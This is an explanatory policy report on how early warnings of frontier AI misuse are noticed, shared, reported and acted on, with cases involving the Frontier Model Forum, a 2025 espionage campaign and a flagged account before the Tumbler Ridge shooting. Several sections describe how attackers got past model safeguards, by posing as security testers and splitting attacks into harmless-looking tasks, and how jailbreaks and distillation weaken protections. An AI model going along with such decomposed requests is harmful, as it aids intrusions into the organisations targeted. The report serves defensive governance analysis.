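# Who should handle early warnings about AI: developers, national bodies or global bodies

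## What counts as an early signal, and what has to be done with one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop them, and people in almost every country use them. When someone uses a model for a harmful purpose, or a developer starts to skimp on safety, the first evidence is usually in the developer's records of customer use and its own test results, though the people at risk may live on another continent.

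*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts the imbalance in information between developers and outsiders among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. Outsiders often learn little of this, partly for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets and security. The leading companies also run models in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use. A recent case, discussed in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hosted internally. Without structured reporting, regulators may not know that such a gap in capability exists. Someone who holds a warning therefore has to decide whom to tell, and the recipient needs some standing to act on it.

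### Early signals

An early signal is information suggesting that a serious AI harm may be coming, before anyone has confirmed the harm or before it is complete. Public health has long had terms for this stage. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* gives definitions, based on those of the World Health Organization (WHO), that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used for its database of outbreak warnings in Doolo zone, Ethiopia. A signal is reported information, possibly a rumour, that nobody has yet verified. It becomes an event once someone verifies it, and an alert once staff have assessed the risk and found that it calls for a response. Each step justifies more action than the one before, so a rumour is reason enough for a visit but not for a vaccination campaign.

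The vocabulary for AI is less settled. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as involving actual harm and an AI hazard as an event that could lead to harm (the OECD is an economic organisation of mostly wealthy states). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "hazard" for a dangerous condition in the system itself, and "incident" for both events that did harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A near miss is thus an incident for Wei and Heim but only a hazard by the OECD's wording. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition as of July 2025. A rule that requires companies to report "incidents" will therefore include or omit many of the most useful warnings, depending on which definition its drafters use.

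Early signals about AI come in two kinds. One kind, a misuse signal, suggests that a person, group or state is using AI to cause harm. Suppose an analyst at a developer finds that a customer with three accounts on the same credit card has spent a month asking a model for fragments of code. Together, the fragments would give access to the pump controls of a water utility in another country. Nobody has attacked the utility, and the customer may be a criminal or a security consultant the utility hired.

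Other signals point to unsafe competition, in which developers or states weaken or skip safety measures to keep up with each other. Suppose a company planned six weeks of tests to find out whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but managers cut the tests to ten days when a rival announced a launch date. An engineer on the testing team knows about the cut. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and ten days may be enough.

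A developer that spots a customer misusing its AI is a witness that may be embarrassed but has little reason to protect the customer. When a developer has cut its own tests, it is the one under suspicion, and its rivals are either under the same pressure to cut tests or glad to see it in trouble. One reporting channel probably cannot serve for both cases. In Bengio and colleagues' account of this pressure, a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset may reason the same way about each other.

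Both kinds of signal leave officials in what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Officials cannot fully escape this dilemma because an early signal is thin evidence by definition.

### Seven tasks

The water utility case shows how much work a single signal creates. Someone has to *notice* the pattern across three accounts. Someone should *share* it with other developers, because a customer blocked by one company can switch to another's model the same afternoon. Someone may have to *report* it to an authority. Someone has to *check* whether the customer is a hired tester and whether the code would work. The utility needs a *warning*. The *response* that follows includes closing the accounts, repairing the control software and perhaps a police investigation. Afterwards, the developer should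 *learn* why its filters missed the activity for the first four weeks. The order can change, since the utility may need its warning before anyone has finished checking.

Often the analyst cannot finish the job alone and escalates the signal, passing it to a higher level that can. The usual reason is that a developer may see the dangerous request but not the harm that follows outside its systems, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

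Early signals tend to get lost between discovery and action. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, separates discovering a risk from acting on it and divides the work among three groups. Finders, such as a company's own testers or outside researchers, discover the problem. A coordinator, here a government clearing house, sorts the reports by severity. Defenders, organised by type of threat, act on them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for the United States, divides the work the same way. It also lists what the country lacked at the time: dependable tests, agreement on which capabilities are dangerous, reasons for finders to report, a coordinator able to use the reports, and someone clearly responsible for each risk.

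*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to an observable response or correction. The true share is probably higher, since companies may well fix some faults quietly, but outsiders can't tell how much higher.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) separates the three terms in its title by timing, direction, purpose and actors. People often use them interchangeably.

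Information sharing is a usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It goes on whether or not a particular event has occurred, and it is meant to help participants learn from one another and prevent harm. One developer might tell another about a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Such exchange depends on trust, and participants stop sharing when they expect to be penalised, sued or put at a commercial disadvantage for being candid.

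Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority, within a set time, of an event that meets a set definition. Reports go one way, typically from company to authority, and the sender usually has a legal duty to file them. The purpose is oversight, since the reports let regulators learn what is going wrong across the industry.

Incident response means containing an event and repairing its damage. It happens in real time, once someone has identified the incident, and who talks to whom depends on the circumstances. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams normally lead, alongside outside contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. In the water example, describing the customer's methods to rival developers would be sharing, notifying a regulator after the pumps had failed would be reporting, and shutting out the attacker and restarting the pumps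 would be response.

This is the industry's own scheme. The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium that AI developers set up and fund, and its members have agreed to share safety information with one another. Two days after the brief came out, the Forum presented the same distinctions at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST and noted that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The definitions are useful whoever wrote them, but the Forum's treatment of near misses and "precursor events", which make up most early signals, is more contestable. It regards voluntary sharing as generally the better channel for them, because broad legal duties would overwhelm officials with reports and discourage companies from talking to each other. Wei and Heim's study of nine safety-critical American industries lends this some support. They found that reporting systems rarely aim both at learning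 and at holding companies to account, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. A considerable drawback of the Forum's arrangement is that an authority would hear of most early signals only when a company chose to mention them. Ziosi and colleagues instead include near misses and threat intelligence in incident reporting.

Much therefore depends on the threshold, the level of harm, capability or evidence at which a duty to report or act begins, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have each set their own. Two of the seven tasks do not fit neatly into the three-part scheme. A call to the water utility before any attack is hardly an exchange among peers, is not a notice to an authority, and comes before there is any incident to respond to. The scheme also has no separate category for a check by someone outside the company.

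### Three levels

Developers have the data and skill to handle early signals. Their staff can read the usage records, reproduce a jailbreak and close an account within minutes, and hardly anyone else can. Developers that work together can also see patterns that span several companies. In testimony in June, Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, described the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers that aren't members have no obligations to it.

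National bodies can demand documents, impose fines or stop a product where a statute allows it. They include a country's regulators, testing institutes and emergency agencies, and here also the European Union and individual US states. Some lack these powers. The two US agencies to which Mehta would send reports, for example, have no mandate to require them. Legal power is also not enough without people to use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists conditions under which reporting to regulators works well, among them that reports reach the right agency, that the agency has the staff to read them, and that regulators and industry share an interest in dealing with the risk. They readily share that interest when a stranger is misusing a model, but much less so when the report concerns the company's own shortcuts.

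Global bodies, which are international organisations, panels or groups of states, can work across borders but have no power over companies except through their members. For disease control, the WHO's *Alert and response* describes a procedure in which WHO staff assess the risk of every verified public health event and pass the information to states, partly through a secure website. AI has a similar need for work across borders, because companies release a model in one country and people use it, and are harmed by it, in others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, holds that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries. But coordination also has drawbacks, and Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, less room for states to try out different rules,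 and long negotiations. For an early signal, the delay caused by negotiations may be the most serious of these.

### Legitimacy and impartiality

Whether people should trust a body's judgement depends on its legitimacy and impartiality as well as its data, power and reach. Legitimacy is a recognised right to decide, which may come from law, consent or representing the people affected. Impartiality means judging a signal without a commercial, political or national stake in the answer.

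A body can receive warnings without having the power to act on them. NASA, the US space agency, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recalled that the system arose because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. People in aviation can report embarrassing incidents to NASA because it doesn't sell airline tickets or fine pilots. But NASA can't ground an airliner based on these reports, because that decision belongs to the aviation regulator.

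A label such as "external" or "independent" is weak evidence of impartiality. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Public bodies can have a stake too. In 2025 the US government shifted the focus of its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, towards standards and innovation. Mehta expects that focus to fit poorly with any duty to collect safety reports.

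Even a body with both qualities needs the means to find things out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and keep going over time. Kenya's AI safety institute had a recognised part in a joint international test of AI agents in 2025, writing new tasks on fraud and phishing and translating test data into Kiswahili. But it did not control the test, which Singapore and the United Kingdom led, and the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

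Each task therefore raises different questions at each level.

| Task | Developers | National bodies | Global bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Was it anyone's job to look? | Could officials see the signal without the company's help? | Could anyone connect signals from several countries? |
| Share | Did rival developers hear in time? | Did agencies tell companies what they knew? | Did states tell other states? |
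| Report | Who decided whether to notify an authority? | Did the law require a report, and from what threshold? | Was there anyone to report to? |
| Check | Did the company judge its own case? | Did the examiners have access and skill? | Would rival states accept the finding? |
| Warn | Did the company tell the people at risk? | Who had the right to go public? | Did the warning reach countries with no developers of their own? |
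| Respond | Could the company contain the problem alone? | Could the authority compel a repair or a halt? | Could the body act before its members agreed? |
| Learn | Did safeguards change at other companies too? | Did the rules change? | Did the lesson cross borders? |

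## The Frontier Model Forum: developers warning each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its founding mandate was to build trusted channels for sharing safety information among companies, governments and other interested groups. So far it has announced one channel, which connects its six members. The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying.

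### The agreement of March 2025

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published by the Frontier Model Forum on 28 March 2025, reports that all six members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Forum staff had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could exchange, and had held some trial briefings. The Forum also alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

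Members may share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. A notice might describe the people behind an attempt, their methods or the technical traces they leave.
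- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting without human direction.

The three categories cover only part of the water utility case. Asking for an attack program in harmless-looking fragments is a way to get around safeguards, so a developer could share the method as a vulnerability. The customer is harder to classify, because the Forum defines threats as threats to the models, and this customer is using an ordinary account to threaten someone else. The company that cut its weapons tests from six weeks to ten days fits none of the categories. The agreement therefore lets members share signs of misuse, but nothing the Forum has published about it provides for one member to warn that another is moving too fast.

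Recipients are also limited in what they may do with a notice. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, nearly all restricted to safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents and safety research. A member that learns from a rival's notice how a new model finds software flaws may build a test for that ability, but presumably may not use the notice to improve its own product. The list does not mention warning anyone outside the membership. The agreement itself may allow such warnings, but its text was not among the Forum's listed *Publications* in September 2026.

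These restrictions help with two legal problems. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and competition law makes rivals wary of exchanging information, since firms that know each other's business can more easily fix prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, that exception has made AI companies cautious because evidence of misuse can include large amounts of customer data.

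The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained publicly who would detect a recipient's misuse of a notice, or what the penalty would be. Some legal doubt evidently remains. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

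### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate scientist or someone planning harm. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

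Nobody outside the Forum can check this. The Forum has not said how many notices members sent, which companies sent them, how soon after a discovery they arrived or how many led to a fix. It has not described a single case, even with the names removed. The Forum says that some of its material is too sensitive to release, and there is good reason to keep the contents secret, since a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. But a yearly count of notices, with the median delay and the share that led to a fix, would not reveal any method of attack.

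Independent evidence on the Forum's results is scarce. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards still differed widely between leading developers, including Forum members. Any information the members have shared with each other has not brought their defences to the same level.

### Copied models: a safety warning or a commercial defence?

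The best-documented use of the channel began with adversarial distillation, which threatens the members' own business. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, an outsider collects the answers in breach of the developer's terms of service.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese companies doing this, according to unnamed people quoted in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

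The scale of the copying shows why one company might need the others. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some 20,000 of these belonged to a single proxy network, a service that sells access to models its customers could not otherwise use. One Chinese developer, MiniMax, turned to a new model within 24 hours of its release. A company that sees only its own accounts cannot tell whether the same network is also using its rivals' models.

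There is a safety argument for sharing this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) argues that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. For instance, a student model trained on a strong model's programming output may pick up most of the skill needed for cyberattacks but little of the training to refuse. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows when the copier releases the student model openly, because anyone can then use it without safeguards.

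But the members also stand to lose money. The Hindustan Times describes a fear that cheaper imitations will take the American companies' customers, and cites an official estimate that copying costs them billions of dollars in profit each year. FDD lists the same business risk alongside intellectual property theft. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted that by July senior US officials were presenting distillation mainly as unfair competition, though the newsletter considered national security the better reason to act.

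How much the copiers have gained is uncertain. As of April, the three companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. IAPS notes that a teacher model's answers do not always improve a student model and may help little with some important training methods. LawAI, a legal research organisation, questions the common assumption that distillation is a form of theft. The uncertainty about gains does not settle the companies' motive, because if copying achieves little, the danger to the public and the loss to the companies are both smaller.

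Cases where the safety and commercial interests diverge are a better test. A Chinese student model with excellent safeguards would be much less dangerous, but it would still take customers and violate the terms of service. A poorly protected model that a developer had trained without copying would be dangerous without violating anyone's terms. The exchange of April 2026 aimed to detect, identify and stop copiers, so it would catch the safer copy and miss the dangerous original. It was therefore both a safety warning and a commercial defence, and the members chose whom to look for based on their commercial interest. The warning may still be correct, but companies that share information when it protects their revenue have not yet shown that they would share it when doing so hurts their business.

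The people under suspicion also have no say. The Forum concedes that every method it describes has innocent uses. For example, a researcher and someone trying to copy a model might both ask it to explain how it graded an answer. If several developers act on the same mistaken notice, the researcher could lose access to most of the leading American models at once, with no common body to appeal to.

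### Speed, skill and candour

The first argument for a consortium is speed. If a copier can change targets within a day, a warning that spends a week with a government office arrives too late. The official alternative also hardly exists yet. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security, but FDD reports that in February 2026 a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up.

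The Forum also keeps its scope narrow so that the people exchanging notices are the specialists who build the defences. If notices circulated more widely, recipients who get many irrelevant ones might overlook an important one.

The Forum puts most weight on candour, which fear of penalties would discourage, as Wei and Heim's findings also suggest. The argument is persuasive for a flaw that several developers share, because each gains from hearing about it. It is weaker when the flaw would embarrass only one developer, because that company can protect its privacy more easily by saying nothing.

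### Who is outside, and who judges

The Forum has six members, all American companies. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are not members, and neither is the maker of Grok, one of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested. A criminal blocked by all six members can turn to any of these companies. The Forum says that sharing among members was only a first step, and that it intends to try voluntary sharing with other frontier companies. It had announced no such partner by September 2026.

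Independent researchers are also outside the Forum, although they find many of the flaws. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to such findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetable for repairs and do not promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite route for reporting a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has better access than most.

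A quarrel between two members in June 2026 showed how much depends on who judges severity. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology leaders then took concerns about Anthropic's models to senior US officials. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off worldwide. It has since restored Fable 5.

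Anthropic said that Amazon had found a narrow weakness that did not justify a recall. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused. Neither company was a neutral judge. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, supplies its computing power and also competes with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic had a new product to defend.

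Jailbreaks are the Forum's standard example of a vulnerability, and both companies had signed the agreement. Press accounts of the dispute do not mention the Forum's channel, but Amazon may have used it as well. One source suggested that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. The channel could not have settled the dispute, because the Forum cannot order a repair and its members then had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak was.

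Anthropic later acknowledged that lack and drafted a scale. In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of its own scale, which news coverage compared to the standard ratings for software flaws. According to Kumari in *Explained*, assessors consider what a jailbreak enables a model to do, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Anthropic's draft usefully guards against leniency by allowing assessors to raise the calculated score but not lower it. But assessors still choose the numbers that go into the calculation, and a scale does not determine whether the developer, the rival or someone else should be the assessor.

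The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hoped to launch by early 2027 a separate standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the planned body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

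### Should a shared warning trigger a duty to report?

The Forum mainly asks lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. It argues that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. Suppose Google's testers find a way round the safeguards on a Microsoft model and tell Microsoft. If the law treated every such notice as a reportable event, Microsoft would have to tell a regulator about a weakness it had barely examined. Microsoft might prefer not to receive further notices, and Google might expect the same treatment in return. The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when officials expect a full account of the cause.

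This argument supports a rule that sharing information through the Forum should not itself create a duty, but not a rule that exempts shared information from duties that would apply anyway. Under such an exemption, a company could avoid having to report a failure to an authority by telling its competitors about it. The Forum does not explicitly ask for this exemption, but its advice to scope the two systems "carefully" leaves room for it.

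Lawmakers could avoid the problem by basing the duty to report on the event itself, regardless of how a company learned of it. Google's notice would then neither create nor remove Microsoft's obligation. Microsoft would have to report any serious damage that someone had already used the flaw to cause. If there was none, the notice could stay private.

The harder disagreement is about near misses, which the Forum would mostly leave to voluntary channels. Companies would choose which near misses to mention to an authority and, under the Forum's advice, would also help define what counts as a reportable incident. They know the technology best but would also benefit most from a narrow definition. An authority could at least ask for the totals that the Forum does not publish. These would show a sudden rise in near misses without exposing any one company's flaw.

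### Governments

Sharing with governments was part of the Forum's mandate from the start, but there is no public sign that it has begun. In February 2026 the Forum planned to set up further channels among industry and governments "as needed", and in May it was still exploring the idea. In September its publication list included no update on information sharing after the May brief and no agreement with any government. Officials can use the November jailbreak scale, which is public, but it contains no warnings.

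Meserole answered in June that many developers already talk to the US government individually, including through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that Congress should strengthen those channels because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He also wanted assurances about when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public.

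The same testimony contains some evidence that the existing channels were not enough. Meserole said that the newest models' hacking abilities had followed a trend visible for nearly two years and should have surprised nobody, but that policymakers' awareness of it was relatively low. The members had agreed more than a year earlier to exchange news of dangerous capabilities. Officials who speak with companies separately also hear only one company's view at a time, whereas the Forum's channel could show that the same customer had approached four developers in a week.

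The gap is even wider outside the United States. If the water utility in the earlier example were in a country with no frontier developer, it would depend on a single company deciding to contact it, because the Forum has announced no way for a warning to reach it.

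## Two misuse warnings held by developers: one passed on, one not

In 2025, two members of the Frontier Model Forum each found a dangerous customer in their records. In September, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into organisations in several countries, and it alerted victims, authorities and other developers. In June, OpenAI had found an account whose user, in British Columbia, had written about gun violence. It closed the account without telling the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people. Gomez and colleagues include both cases among the ten incidents in their stress test, and list OpenAI's as a "failed escalation of credible risk signal".

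### The espionage campaign of September 2025

One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged suspicious activity in mid-September, and human investigators took over. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude they were security professionals testing a client's defences and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

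Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, testified under oath on 17 December that the detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed hostile activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Asked why it had taken that long, Graham cited the divided tasks and the attackers' efforts to disguise where they were working from. A victim might have noticed an intruder in its own network, but the developer was far better placed to see one group working on 30 networks at once.

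During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It also passed technical details to partners, including other frontier developers with which it has sharing agreements. Its report gives no dates for these notices, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic told the victims before the governments, or whether it told all 30 targets. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. A day later Anthropic corrected its public summary to say that Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands per second at its peak.

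Security experts complained that the public report gave defenders little they could use. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let an organisation check whether the same intruder has been in its systems. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

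Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with firms and laboratories that have agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Publishing them would also have shown the attackers what to change. But a hospital or water company without such an agreement had only the news coverage, which gave it no indicators to search for in its own logs.

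### When a company names a state

Anthropic stated with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had identified the hackers. Klein later told CyberScoop that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and that the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein had further evidence but could not disclose it all. Working hours are easy to fake, and outsiders could not examine the overlap with known groups, which was stronger evidence. SC Media added that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly confirmed the finding.

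China rejected the accusation the day after publication. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking and rejects smears made under the pretext of cybersecurity (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, did not dispute the link but found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, unless they wanted the world to notice. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the best available.

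American politicians quickly took up the accusation. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, but at the hearing one congressman called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and the chairman called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Democrats used it to argue against President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham also cited it in arguing for limits on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

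None of this makes the attribution wrong. Anthropic had evidence that nobody else had, and a target that knows who is behind an intrusion can better guess what the intruder wants. But Anthropic had a commercial and political stake in the answer, and there was no neutral body to hear China's denial or examine Anthropic's evidence. A government that accuses another state must at least answer for the diplomatic consequences. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, had already examined the friction that such accusations cause.

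A company can warn victims at once without naming a culprit, and leave the naming until a government or other investigators have tested the evidence. Anthropic came closer to this in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which links one group of hackers to Russia and notes that the finding agrees with earlier public reporting on that group.

The hearing also showed how little the public knows about how the government receives developers' warnings. One congressman asked which division of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, and another asked what the department and CISA can see of such incidents. Graham could not answer either question, and called for stronger channels between developers and the government.

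### The account that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged the British Columbia account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Roughly a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to press reports recounted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. The company's rule was to refer an account when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI judged that the account did not meet this standard and banned the user.

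On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and finally herself, DW reports. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. After the police named her, the company found that she had got round its ban with a second ChatGPT account, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

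OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is hardly imminent. In that case, the rule itself is at fault. An imminence test suits an emergency call, but it screens out most early signals, including those that leave time for slower measures such as a home visit or a check on access to guns. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the threat was credible. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history.

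Canadian privacy law left the choice to the company. A business "may" disclose personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but does not have to, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. The police, who had the recognised right to act on this kind of threat, were never told about it.

After the story broke in February, the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and came away disappointed. Two days later the company promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of dangerous users. It said it would have referred the account under its new thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

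Governments have mostly applied pressure. In February, Canada's justice minister threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change its approach. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Days later, the province was asking Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*).

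### Why most alarms are false

A company that told the police about every alarming conversation would mostly report people who were never going to hurt anyone. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, which implies about 700 million weekly users. Apart from that rough total, the figures that follow are invented for illustration.

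Suppose that one user in a million, or 700 people, is planning serious violence. An automated scan catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 630 real threats, but 0.1 per cent of nearly 700 million is about 700,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is:

630 ÷ (630 + 700,000) ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

More than 99.9 per cent of the scan's flags are wrong, even though it seems very accurate, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would still leave 70,000 innocent people under suspicion and more than 99 per cent of flags wrong.

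In this example, the alarms then go through two rounds of human checking. The company's reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms, and police officers with access to police records then dismiss 95 per cent of the rest. Each round also wrongly drops a tenth of the real threats.

| Stage (illustrative) | Real threats remaining | Harmless people remaining | Chance that a remaining person is a real threat |
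|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 700 | about 700 million | 1 in 1 million |
| After the automated scan | 630 | 700,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the company's reviewers | 567 | 7,000 | 1 in 13 |
| After a check of police records | 510 | 350 | 3 in 5 |

The developer should sift the flags first. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 700,000 flags would occupy about 100 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company can afford. Sending every flag to the police would overwhelm them and expose the private conversations of many harmless people, some of them in a mental health crisis.

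But the developer is poorly placed to do the last round, because by then the useful evidence is likely to be outside the chat, such as earlier police calls to the same address, a court order or a gun licence. If the company waited until it was nearly certain, it would be waiting for knowledge it cannot get. In the example, the sensible point to hand over is after the company's own review, even though 12 out of 13 referrals would still concern harmless people.

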